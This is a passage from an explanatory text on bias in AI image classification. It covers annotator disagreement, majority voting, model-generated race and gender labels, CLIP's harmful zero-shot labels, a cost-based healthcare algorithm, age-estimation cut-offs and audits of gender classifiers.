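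Some of this gap could come from errors accumulating across features. If an annotator wrongly reports each of the three features 10% of the time, and the errors are independent, a harmless dog will get at least one wrong report 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, of the time. Someone who judges the dog as a whole might make fewer such errors. But this is unlikely to be the full explanation, because asking about the features first did not significantly change the verdicts.

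A third group answered the factual questions knowing their purpose, such as deciding whether the clothes could be worn in an office or school. Their answers still implied significantly different results from the direct judgements, so a lack of context does not fully explain the difference. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation because a wrong verdict may harm somebody, whereas a factual mistake only misdescribes a picture. The experiment did not test this hypothesis directly.

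Models trained on the factual answers were less accurate and wrongly found more violations when the researchers tested them against people's direct judgements. Training on factual answers reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, training on direct judgements improved accuracy by 5.5%, while using a larger model with the factual labels improved it by only 2.1%.

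These figures probably overstate what would happen with ordinary pictures, because the researchers selected items in which at least one feature could arguably be present. They also didn't ask anyone to sort people by gender, age or ethnicity, but the same problem could arise there. For example, a shop might collect answers to "Does this person look under 18?" and use them to decide whom to turn away. Annotators asked whether to turn the person away might answer differently, though not necessarily more leniently. If they worried more about admitting a child than about refusing an adult, they might count more borderline faces as under 18.

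### "Male" as the default

Sometimes a picture offers little evidence for any label. In *REVISE*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) examined such cases in COCO and OpenImages, two large collections of everyday photographs. They considered a person's gender unlikely to be identifiable if the person covered fewer than 1,000 pixels or if face-detection software found no face. Among such people who still had a gender label, 77% in COCO and 69% in OpenImages were labelled "male".

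The imbalance depended on the scene. "Male" was 4.5 times as common as "female" in outdoor transport scenes, 2.9 times as common on sports fields and in parks, and 1.2 times as common in shopping and dining scenes. Wang and colleagues concluded that annotators guess from the surroundings when the person provides no cues.

These percentages are not error rates, since nobody knows the true gender of the people in the pictures. Men may outnumber women in some of the scenes, and a person facing away from the camera can have a visible hairstyle or dress. But a model trained on the labels can learn to classify a distant figure on a sports field as a man, and a test with labels from the same source would count that answer as correct.

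COCO's gender labels come from image captions. Researchers later labeled an image male if at least one caption contained "man" and none mentioned "woman", and vice versa. The caption writers did not have to choose between two genders, and could write "person" if they could not tell. The default of describing people as men or women therefore came from how people ordinarily describe pictures, and it became a gender label only when the researchers searched the captions for those two words.

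Researchers have also used unreliable gender labels. German Credit is the third most popular dataset in Fabris and colleagues' survey of fairness research, used in 35 articles. Many studies use it to compare men with women, although existing documentation shows that nobody can reliably recover a person's sex from the data.

Wang and colleagues recommend that dataset makers give annotators clearer guidance and delete gender labels where gender definitely can't be determined. This would help with distant figures, but it would also give more influence to whoever writes the guidance.

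### Annotators work for clients

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, studied that influence over several weeks at annotation companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia. They also interviewed managers at larger annotation companies and engineers at a Berlin firm that used labelled images, for 24 interviews in total. The companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia hire people from poor and vulnerable groups. In 2019 the Buenos Aires office employed about 200 people, mostly young and from very poor neighbourhoods.

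Miceli and colleagues found that the interests and priorities of people above the annotators strongly shaped how images were labeled, whereas earlier research had largely blamed biased labels on annotators' personal views. Clients turned their needs into instructions and categories, which the annotators applied to the images. The people involved generally treated this as a technical matter and took the categories for granted.

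The researchers chose companies with traditional hierarchies because they expected decisions to be easier to trace there. Their findings may therefore not apply equally to people who label images on online platforms and never meet a manager. The findings are compatible, however, with interviews by Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker, who found that workers' own views on identity affected labels where clients' instructions gave no guidance.

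Online platforms put pressure on workers in other ways. For example, Balagopalan and colleagues, who aimed to pay at least $12 an hour, recruited only people whose approval rating on Amazon's Mechanical Turk exceeded 98%. This is a sensible way to exclude careless workers, but it also gives workers a reason to avoid answers that a client might reject. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers in *The Consensus Trap* and found that workers in insecure jobs often put the client's expectations ahead of their honest opinion to avoid losing money. Clients may also select annotators partly for how rarely they disagree with others.

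Both practices make agreement harder to interpret. If ten annotators independently see a face as South Asian, their agreement is good evidence of how the face looks to people like them. It is much weaker evidence if each gave the answer they expected from the other nine.

### What majority voting discards

When annotators disagree, dataset makers commonly use majority voting, which gives each item the label that most annotators chose. If no label has a majority, they may discard the item or ask another annotator. According to *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), majority voting is easy to implement and often performs well compared with more complicated methods, but it may exclude valid minority views.

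It can also create inconsistencies that no annotator introduced. Suppose 60% of the available annotators would label a certain kind of face "White" and 40% would label it "South Asian", and that each of them always gives the same answer. If three annotators, picked at random, label each photograph, the probability that "White" wins is

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

About 35% of these very similar faces will therefore get the label "South Asian", and a model will be trained to detect a difference that isn't there. More annotators would make the labels more consistent, and with 101 per photograph "White" would win about 98% of the time. But the dataset would contain almost no sign that 40% of people see the faces differently.

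*Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) describes how, in hate-speech data, a vote can give opposite labels to two sentences with similar content. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) compared each annotator's answers with the majority's. In texts labelled for emotion, agreement with the majority on "disgust" was below a kappa of 0.3 for 27 of the 82 annotators. In texts labelled for positive or negative sentiment, agreement was similarly low for more than 450 annotators, about a third of the total.

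Some of those annotators may have been careless or misunderstood the task. But on "joy", most annotators agreed with the majority to a similar degree. Carelessness should have reduced agreement on both emotions, so at least some of the 27 probably had a different idea of what counts as disgust.

There are several ways to keep such differences. The simplest is to train on every answer separately, as Balagopalan and colleagues did. If 12 of 20 annotators say that a dog breaks the rule, the model sees the same picture with 12 labels of "violation" and 8 of "no violation". When it gives "violation" a probability of p, its average penalty is

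−0.6 ln(p) − 0.4 ln(1 − p)

This is smallest when p is 0.6, so training pushes the model towards the share of annotators who saw a violation. But the share does not show who they were, or whether the same people disagreed each time.

Another option is to predict each annotator's answers. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes training either a separate model for every annotator or one shared model with a separate output for each. It also tries grouping annotators and training on each group's labels. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, the shared model matched or outperformed the baseline models on all seven subjective tasks tested. The spread of its predictions was also a better guide to where annotators would disagree than the usual estimates of model uncertainty.

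The main drawback of these methods is that they need more labels. Balagopalan and colleagues paid about $23,800 for 480,000 judgements, or about five cents each, so 20 judgements of one picture cost about a dollar. A model of an individual annotator also needs many answers from that person, which is difficult when workers label a few pictures and leave. Somebody still has to decide what the system will do when its simulated annotators disagree, since a system that controls the door to a changing room must either open it or keep it shut.

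Even a perfect record of disagreement covers only the answers on the list, and the person in the picture does not get a vote.

### Models as annotators

Many annotators are now models, partly because human annotation is expensive. LAION-400M is a collection of about 400 million captioned web images used to train image models such as CLIP. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) found nearly 200 million usable pictures of people in the collection and used models to label the perceived gender and race of all of them. At five cents per judgement, having one human judge each picture would cost about $10 million.

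To label gender, the researchers gave 3 million cropped pictures to three models that can answer questions about images. They asked the models whether each picture showed only men, only women, or both, or whether the gender was unclear, and told them to answer only if sure. Agreement among the three models, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.735. The researchers then selected 100,000 pictures, most of them with unanimous labels, and used them to train a smaller classifier that could label the entire collection. Its 97.2% accuracy on held-out pictures measures how often it matched the models' consensus, mostly on pictures the models had already agreed on.

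The race labels required more decisions. Girrbach and colleagues combined the lists from FairFace and two similar datasets into seven races and added "unclear". To find candidates for each race, they searched the captions for associated words and countries, so they had to assign countries to races. They moved Iran from South Asian to Middle Eastern, listed the United States under both Black and White, and acknowledged that such choices were subjective.

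They took a million pictures for each race and kept only those for which all three models predicted the race that the caption suggested. This left 33.5% of the candidates for "Black" but only 2.7% of those for "Latino". The classifier therefore learned "Latino" only from the few pictures that all three models had classified as Latino. It correctly classified 91% of the test pictures labelled Latino, probably in part because the filter had removed the difficult cases. The same filter could produce the kind of narrow category that Khan and Fu suspected in older datasets, one that includes Koreans but leaves out many Filipinos.

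Two people checked a sample of 648 pictures. On race, their agreement with each other was 0.654 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two annotators. The average agreement between a person and the classifier was 0.638, so by this standard the classifier was almost as good as another human annotator. But the two people often disagreed about who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about who was East Asian or Southeast Asian, and the classifier's single label for each face doesn't show that uncertainty.

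Offering "unclear" reduced the pressure to guess. More than half the pictures got that label for race, and the classifier used it more often than the two human annotators did. In the sample, the classifier never confused "male" with "female", although it sometimes inferred gender from clothing when the person was mostly hidden. There was no non-binary category. Girrbach and colleagues argued that appearance is not enough to identify non-binary people, and added that models and human annotators rarely use the label. They recognised that leaving it out contributes to the erasure of non-binary people from datasets.

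The best argument for such labels is that they allow audits of collections too large for people to label. The share of people labelled Middle Eastern was about three times as high in images whose captions contained words about crime as in the whole collection. The researchers also found that the proportion of women pictured with a word, such as the name of an occupation, predicted roughly 60% to 70% of the variation in how strongly CLIP and the image generator Stable Diffusion associated that word with women or men. Individual mistakes matter less in these statistics, but systematic ones still bias them. The classifier labelled White people "unclear" more often than others, for example, so it probably undercounted them. Girrbach and colleagues release the race and gender labels only on request and say that nobody should use them for surveillance or profiling.

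Researchers can also use models to judge which human labels are mistakes. The gender classifier agreed with only 90% of the human labels in FACET, a collection of pictures. Several other models disagreed with the labels at a similar rate, and after looking at examples, the researchers attributed the result to errors in about 10% of the labels. They may well be right, since some of the people in the pictures were partly hidden. But the models could also share a bias, in which case their agreement would make correct human labels look wrong.

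In many projects, annotators now only check labels suggested by a model instead of labeling the data from scratch. Munir and colleagues report that workers are much more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to make the effort to disagree. An annotator who finds "male" already filled in for a distant figure on a sports field has even less reason to change it to "unclear".

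## How do the label set, the target and the threshold change the results?

A system's answers depend partly on annotators' labels and partly on the label set, target and threshold that designers choose. Each of these design choices can change who gets a mistaken or insulting result, even if the people and their records stay the same.

### Typing in the categories

In zero-shot classification, developers train a model on pictures and captions, and a user types in the categories afterwards. The best-known model of this kind is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet.

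CLIP consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, or vector, and the other does the same for a piece of text. The training program takes a batch of N pictures with their captions and measures how closely each picture's vector points in the same direction as each caption's. This measure, the cosine similarity, is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For a picture vᵢ with caption eᵢ, the penalty is

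−log [ exp(cos(vᵢ, eᵢ)/τ) / (exp(cos(vᵢ, e₁)/τ) + … + exp(cos(vᵢ, e_N)/τ)) ]

where τ is a number that the program also adjusts. This is the softmax and the negative logarithm from the shop's classifier, except that the wrong answers are now the other captions in the batch. A matching penalty compares each caption with all the pictures. As Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, point out, the calculation never uses labels for race or gender, so any social pattern has to enter through the text.

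To classify a photograph, a user types sentences such as "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman". The program computes the photograph's similarity to each sentence, typically multiplies the similarities by 100, and applies softmax to turn them into probabilities, so a small difference in similarity can produce a large difference in probability. Suppose a boy's photograph has a similarity of 0.25 to "a photo of a man" and 0.26 to "a photo of a criminal". Softmax gives "criminal" 73% and "man" 27%. If the user adds "a photo of a boy", with a similarity of 0.28, the similarity to "criminal" is still 0.26, but its probability falls to 11%, while "boy" gets 84% and "man" 4%.

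### Adding the word "child"

OpenAI's researchers measured this effect in the paper that introduced CLIP, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They had CLIP classify 10,000 faces from FairFace using 21 labels. Fourteen labels combined FairFace's seven races with two genders, three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"), and four were non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan"). A portrait cannot show that somebody is a thief, so the researchers counted the crime-related labels as mistakes, along with the non-human ones.

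CLIP gave 4.9% of the faces a non-human label. The rate was about 14% for Black faces and below 8% for every other race. CLIP gave a crime-related label to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women. Both rates were highest among people aged 20 or under, at about 18% for crime-related labels and 14% for non-human ones. The crime-related rate was about 12% between the ages of 20 and 60, and zero above 70.

The researchers then added a single label, "child", and ran the test again. The table gives the percentage of faces in each age group that got any of the seven harmful labels.

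| Age | Original 21 labels | With "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 30.3 | 2.3 |
| 3–9 | 35.0 | 4.3 |
| 10–19 | 29.5 | 14.7 |
| 20–29 | 16.3 | 15.0 |
| 30–39 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| 40–49 | 18.5 | 18.2 |
| 50–59 | 19.1 | 18.6 |
| 60–69 | 16.2 | 15.5 |
| Over 70 | 10.4 | 9.4 |

The original list had no good label for a five-year-old, because every harmless label described a man or a woman. Adding a label doesn't change a face's similarity to the existing labels, so any face whose label changed must have moved to "child". CLIP had therefore given 30.7% of the children aged 3 to 9 a harmful label only because "child", the best match, was missing. The same must be true of the 1% of people over 70 whom CLIP now labelled as children, which is also wrong but much less insulting.

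Among people aged 10 to 19, the new label removed only half of the harmful answers. "Child" describes a 17-year-old poorly, and "teenager" might have worked better. Adding a label also left the model itself unchanged, so anyone who leaves out "child" will get the old results.

### Why White faces got more crime-related labels

CLIP gave a crime-related label to 24.9% of White faces and 16.4% of Black ones, the opposite of what we would expect if the model repeated the stereotype of the Black criminal. CLIP labels a face "criminal" only if that label scores higher than all the others, so the rate also depends on how well the other labels fit.

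The labels for White people seem to have fitted badly. When OpenAI used typed-in labels to classify race alone, CLIP was right about 58.3% of White faces and 91.3% of all the others. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) compared the scores of "a photo of a person" and "a photo of a white person" for White faces in three datasets. The sentence that did not mention race scored higher for 51%, 54% and 33% of them. For Black and Asian faces, the sentence that named the race tended to score higher. People who write captions probably seldom mention that somebody is white, so CLIP had fewer chances to learn what "white man" looks like. "Criminal" could then score higher than "white man" for a White man's face, while "black man" matched a Black man's face well enough to score highest.

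The model also assigned non-human labels to 14.4% of Black faces and 5.5% of White ones. It might have classified some of those faces as "criminal" if the non-human labels had not been available. Together, the two kinds of mistake affected almost equal shares of Black faces (30.8%) and White ones (30.4%).

If this explanation is right, Black faces should have the higher crime-related rate when the model is given no racial labels. Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, though for a different purpose. They kept OpenAI's seven harmful labels and replaced the other fourteen with one, "human being". They used photographs of 597 people who had stated their own race and all wore the same grey T-shirt. The large models they tested labelled 77% of the Black faces "criminal", 71% of the Latino ones, 61% of the White ones and 28% of the Asian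 ones.

The explanation predicts this order, but the models and photographs both differed from OpenAI's, so the comparison is not clean. The rates are also very high, probably in part because only one harmless label was available. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that someone could easily reverse such results by choosing other labels, or even a synonym for "human being". They argue that the harm matters anyway, since they had followed the standard instructions for using the models. That is a fair warning to users, who are likely to follow the same instructions. But because the results depend on the choice of labels, 77% should not be quoted as a fixed property of a model.

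### What later models do

Other researchers have repeated OpenAI's test with nearly the same labels. *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (2022) used a smaller version of CLIP and put "a photo of a" before each label. *DataComp* (2023), a project that compares ways of selecting training data, tested two of its best models, using the crime-related and non-human labels in separate runs. The table shows the percentage of FairFace faces that received a crime-related label.

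| Race in FairFace | OpenAI's test | Smaller CLIP | DataComp, faces blurred in training | DataComp, extra data sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 24.9 | 26.9 | 24.3 | 16.8 |
| Black | 16.4 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 18.4 |
| Indian | 24.4 | 2.7 | 8.8 | 21.5 |
| Latino | 10.8 | 4.8 | 14.3 | 22.9 |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7 | 8.8 | 23.7 | 20.9 |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 35.3 |
| East Asian | 1.3 | 0.5 | 8.6 | 30.9 |

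In these three later tests, no group received non-human labels at a rate above 0.2%, compared with 14.4% for Black faces in OpenAI's test. It is hard to say how much of this difference is due to the models, because OpenAI did not make clear what wording it had put around its labels. *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* found that accuracy fell considerably without the phrase "a photo of a", so some of the difference may come from the wording.

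Crime-related labels remained common, however. White faces received them at the highest rate of any group in the first DataComp model and at the lowest rate in the second, which gave such labels to more than a third of Southeast Asian faces. Both models used the same label set, so it cannot explain the reversal. The developers had blurred the faces they detected in the first model's training pictures, whereas the second model also learned from four outside collections with unblurred faces.

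Al Sahili and colleagues likewise concluded that the source of the training data matters most. They compared OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP, a set of models that others trained by the same method on LAION's public collections. The two CLIP models assigned crime-related labels to 8% and 13% of FairFace faces, while the four OpenCLIP models assigned them to between 3% and 6%. No model assigned non-human labels to more than 1% of faces.

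They also tried several corrections, and one result shows the risk of relying on group fairness alone. They measured disparity as the difference between two groups' rates divided by the lower rate, so rates of 12% and 8% give 0.5. Removing directions associated with gender and race from CLIP's text vectors reduced the average racial disparity in the larger CLIP model from 5.28 to 0.98, but it did so by raising the share of all faces given a crime-related label from 13% to 30%.

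A label set can produce insults even if nobody deliberately put insulting words in it. *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (2024) used ImageNet's standard list of 1,000 categories to test models on videos of people. Hardly any of those categories describe people, so almost any label a model chose for a person would be wrong, and the researchers had to decide which wrong labels were harmful. They counted a prediction as harmful only if most of the model's top five labels were harmful, such as "gorilla". A stricter or looser rule would have given a different rate of harmful predictions for the same models.

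In zero-shot classification, the user chooses the labels. OpenAI's researchers noted that any developer can define a category and CLIP "will provide some result". *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026) examines a model that highlights the part of a picture that matches a phrase. Its developers trained it for this task on 2,274,513 phrases, none of which contains the words "criminal", "thief" or "terrorist", but users can still ask it to find the criminal among four people. The test counts the model as fair if it places 25% of the highlighting on each person. That is a sensible definition of equal treatment, but one could also argue that the only acceptable response is to highlight nobody, and the paper separately considers a policy of refusing.

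The words users type carry associations from the training data. Besides the link between crime words and people who look Middle Eastern, Girrbach and colleagues found that crime-related content in LAION-400M occurred more often than expected with men and with people who look Black. Someone who types "criminal" into a model trained on this collection is in effect asking which face most resembles the pictures that other people captioned that way.

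### Medical cost as a stand-in for medical need

A designer who leaves race out of the label set can still bring it back through the target. In the standard example, a large American hospital system used a commercial program to find patients for a scheme that offered extra care to people with complex health problems. Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues described it in *Science* in 2019, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*.

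The program gave every patient a risk score based on insurance data such as diagnoses, medicines and past costs. It did not use race. The hospital system automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the scheme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The program predicted each patient's total medical costs in the coming year. This seemed a reasonable target, because sick people usually cost more and insurers record every payment.

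Obermeyer and his colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. Black and White patients with the same score later had similar costs, so the program predicted costs, as it was designed to, about equally well for both groups. But the Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

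Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They received less care, probably in part because they had poorer access and less trust in doctors. A program that predicted costs correctly would therefore rank a Black patient below an equally sick White one. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

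They also trained three new models on the same patients' data, changing only the target. When the target was total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% were Black. The figure was 21.0% when the target was avoidable cost, such as the cost of emergency visits, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic illnesses. Each model was the best of the three at finding patients with high values of its own target, so none was simply a worse model.

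The program's manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own national data and worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health and cost. The new target reduced the excess of chronic illnesses among Black patients with the same score by 84%. Chronic illnesses are an imperfect target too, because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer of them diagnosed. Cost would have been the right target for an insurer planning its budget, but it was a mistake to treat predicted spending as predicted need.

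### Construct validity

Social scientists discuss this mistake in terms of construct validity. A construct is a property that nobody can observe directly, such as medical need, intelligence or creditworthiness, so researchers have to infer it from something they can observe. A measure has construct validity to the extent that it captures the intended construct. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought the idea into research on algorithmic fairness in their 2021 paper *Measurement and Fairness*, which divides construct validity into several tests.

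Face validity requires only that a measure look plausible, and cost does. Convergent validity requires it to agree with other accepted measures of the same construct. Cost partly passes this test because it rises with illness, which may be why so few people questioned it. Content validity requires the measure to cover the relevant parts of the construct and nothing else. Cost fails this test because it leaves out untreated illness and includes differences in access to care. Discriminant validity, a related test, requires that a measure not vary with things the construct doesn't depend on. Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the measure. A hospital that spends more on patients with high predicted costs will raise their recorded costs, and next year's model may learn from those costs.

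A hospital can record its costs to the cent, and a model can predict them well, even if cost is not a valid measure of how much care patients need. Obermeyer and his colleagues could find the problem with using cost only because they had a second measure of health to compare it with.

For some labels, no such comparison is possible. "Suspicious person", in OpenAI's list, describes an observer's reaction, and there is no agreed fact about the person in the portrait that a second measure could check. Age is at the other extreme, because the construct is time since birth and a birth certificate measures it very well. Age is therefore useful for studying thresholds, since we can calculate the errors exactly.

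### What a threshold hides

A threshold determines which of a model's associations people see. In another experiment in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, OpenAI's researchers had CLIP label portraits of members of the US Congress from a list of 300 occupations. When they kept only labels with a probability of at least 4%, the top labels for both genders included "lawmaker" and "legislator". When they lowered the threshold to 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

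Lowering the threshold could also make the results for men and women look more alike. When the researchers used a list of labels that commercial image services had returned for the same portraits, CLIP applied "executive" and "military person" only to men at a 4% threshold, but to both men and women at 0.5%. An auditor who tested a single threshold could therefore miss a stereotype or overstate one, depending on the labels in the list.

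### Two cut-offs for a 17-year-old

Suppose the shop starts to sell beer in a country where the legal age is 18, and its camera now estimates customers' ages. Assume that the estimates are right on average and that their errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 years. If the shop sets a cut-off of c, a customer whose true age is a passes with probability

1 − Φ((c − a)/3)

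where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. For a 17-year-old and a cut-off of 18, z is 1/3, and the customer passes about 37% of the time. The next table compares this customer with an adult of 22.

| Cut-off | 17-year-old passes | 22-year-old fails |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 37% | 9% |
| 19.5 | 20% | 20% |
| 21 | 9% | 37% |
| 25 | 0.4% | 84% |

No cut-off reduces both errors, so whoever chooses one has to decide how bad each error is. We can make the decision explicit. Suppose that equal numbers of 17-year-olds and 22-year-olds come to the shop, and that selling to a 17-year-old is w times as bad as stopping a 22-year-old. The total harm is then proportional to

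w × P(17-year-old passes) + P(22-year-old fails)

and it is smallest when

c = 19.5 + 1.8 ln(w)

If the errors are equally bad, w is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the best cut-off is 19.5, halfway between the two ages. A cut-off of 25 is best only if w is about 21, meaning that selling beer to the minor is about 21 times as bad as stopping the adult. A cut-off of 18 is best only if w is about 0.43, meaning that stopping the adult is more than twice as bad as selling beer to the minor. If this shop chose 18, it would therefore be putting the adult's convenience first, even though 18 may look neutral because it appears in the law.

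The priorities that a cut-off reflects also depend on who the customers are. If there are nine 22-year-olds for every 17-year-old, w must be nine times as large to justify the same cut-off, because there are more adults to inconvenience. A cut-off of 18 then fits someone who thinks selling to a 17-year-old is about four times as bad as refusing a 22-year-old, and a cut-off of 25 fits someone who thinks it is about 190 times as bad.

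The consequences of failing the check matter just as much. Many British shops follow Challenge 25, a policy under which staff ask anyone who looks under 25 for proof of age. An adult who fails loses a few seconds, so a high value of w is easy to defend. If the camera controlled a locked door and nobody could appeal, the same cut-off would keep out 84% of 22-year-olds, all of whom are entitled to enter. The cut-off is also harsher on adults without a passport or driving licence.

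### Measured accuracy and legal limits

General-purpose image models are poor at estimating age from faces. CLIP with typed-in labels chose the correct one of FairFace's nine age ranges for 57.1% of White faces and 54.3% of other faces. Training a simple classifier on CLIP's features raised both figures to between 63% and 64%. The two models in *DataComp* scored about 34%. All these figures measure agreement with annotators who guessed the ages from photographs.

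Specialised programs do better, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests them against recorded ages. In 2024 it published results for six programs on about 11.5 million photographs from government files. On visa photographs, the average size of the error was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 in NIST's previous test ten years earlier. NIST still accepts new programs for testing, so the best programs of late 2026 may well be more accurate.

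An average error of 3.1 years is larger than the error assumed for the shop's imaginary camera. If errors are normally distributed, their average size is about 0.8 standard deviations, so 3.1 years corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.9. A 17-year-old would then pass a cut-off of 25 about 2% of the time instead of 0.4%. Accuracy also varied with sex, region of birth, age and picture quality, and errors were almost always larger for women. A single cut-off can therefore produce different error rates for different groups.

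Legal age limits also vary. The minimum age for buying alcohol is 18 in Britain and 21 in the United States. Since July 2025, Britain has required websites that show pornography to use "highly effective" age checks to keep out under-18s, and in June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law with the same age limit. Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts.

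These laws define the category, "under 18" or "under 16", but they generally let the company or its supplier choose the estimated age at which somebody passes. Australia's limit of 16 makes that choice especially hard. With a margin of seven years, like the one in Challenge 25, the cut-off would be 23, and most users between 16 and 20 would have to prove their age in some other way. Many 16-year-olds have no driving licence, and the Australian law forbids platforms to make government identification the only option. With a smaller margin, fewer users aged 16 or over would need other proof, but more 15-year-olds would pass.

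## What do gender and ethnicity classifiers assume about people?

A gender classifier can have consistent labels and a carefully chosen threshold and still rest on doubtful assumptions about gender. In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) checked 58 papers on automatic gender recognition, published between 1995 and 2017, for three such assumptions: that there are only two genders, that a person's gender cannot change, and that it shows in the body. Of these papers, 28 were mainly about recognising gender, and the other 30 used gender recognition to test a more general method.

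| Share of papers that assume gender is | Binary | Fixed | Visible in the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers about recognising gender | 92.9% | 71.4% | 82.1% |
| Papers testing a general method | 96.7% | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| All 58 papers | 94.8% | 72.4% | 60.3% |

The figures for the first assumption are reliable, because a paper's labels show how many genders it allows for. The evidence for the second is weaker, because few papers discussed whether gender can change and Keyes had to rely on passing remarks. In one, researchers wrote that they suspected a picture tagged as female showed "a man in a wig". In another, researchers called gender, age and race biological traits, which Keyes took to mean traits that people cannot change at will. Someone could write either remark without having a view on whether people can change gender.

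The assumption that gender is permanent matters when somebody stores the classification. A program that classifies one photograph at a time doesn't depend on it. Keyes mentions a proposal to speed up face recognition by predicting a person's gender first and then searching only the records that match. If a woman's record dates from before her transition and lists her as male, the program would search the women's records and miss hers.

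The third assumption doesn't fit how people judge gender in daily life. According to the sociologists Keyes cites, people also go by dress, posture and voice, then justify their guess by pointing to the body. Commercial classifiers may similarly rely on things a person can change, such as makeup. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (Rondina, Vinci and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research in which the lips, eyes, cheeks and makeup affected such programs' results more than skin or hair length did.

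Keyes's main objection would apply however accurate gender classifiers became. These programs assign people a gender from outside, whereas Keyes holds that a person's own knowledge decides what gender they are. In Keyes's view, adding transgender people (those whose gender differs from the sex assigned to them at birth) to the training data would not help, because a program that defines their gender without their consent cannot be inclusive. Much of this argument depends on the premise that self-knowledge decides gender. Someone who thinks gender depends partly on how others see a person can agree that classifiers often get people wrong and still believe there is something for them to detect.

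### Photographs of transgender and non-binary people

In *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) tested commercial services on people who do not fit these assumptions. They collected 2,450 public Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven hashtags that people had put on their own pictures: #woman, #man, #transwoman, #transman, #nonbinary, #genderqueer and #agender. Each photograph showed one clear face. They treated the hashtag as the correct answer, so "male" was correct for both #man and #transman. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

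| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 99.4 | 95.1 | 98.6 | 100.0 | 98.3 |
| #man | 95.4 | 98.3 | 97.4 | 99.4 | 97.6 |
| #transwoman | 90.6 | 77.4 | 94.3 | 87.1 | 87.3 |
| #transman | 61.7 | 76.0 | 71.4 | 72.8 | 70.5 |

The researchers needed no experiment to enter 0% for the other three hashtags, because the services could only return "male" or "female". The average accuracy is 88.4% over the four hashtags in the table and 50.5% over all seven. A company that tests its classifier only on pictures labelled "male" or "female" will report something like 88.4%.

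The hashtags are an imperfect guide because people who tag a picture #transman have chosen to say they are transgender, and they may look different on average from trans men who tag theirs #man. Still, the gap between #man and #transman is 27 percentage points, and it appears in all four services.

A forced choice can require very little evidence. In the researchers' preliminary tests, Clarifai's service gave one young woman a 0.500002 probability of being female, which was enough to label her female. The companies' image-labelling services decide on each label separately, so Microsoft's could return both "man" and "woman" for one trans man. But they had no way to take account of what people said about themselves. One person's caption asked readers, in capitals, not to use "girl" or "she", and every gender classifier returned "female".

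### Unequal errors within two categories

In *Gender Shades*, the best-known audit of gender classifiers, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) kept the two gender categories and examined whose faces were misclassified. They assembled the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from 1,270 official portraits of parliamentarians in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these parliaments because they had many women and, between them, a wide range of skin colours. A dermatologist assigned each face one of six skin types, which the researchers grouped into "lighter" and "darker". They labelled gender using names, titles such as "Ms", and appearance. In April and May 2017, they ran the portraits through three commercial services.

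| Percentage misclassified | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |

(The paper defines its error rate as the share of a classifier's answers that are wrong, but the numbers fit its other results only if they are the share of each group that the classifier got wrong.)

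Comparing only women with men, or only lighter with darker faces, would have hidden the worst of this. In *Race and Gender*, Gebru compares this problem to a 1976 lawsuit in which Black women accused General Motors of discrimination. They lost because the company hired both women and Black people, even though the women were white secretaries and the Black people were men who worked in its factories.

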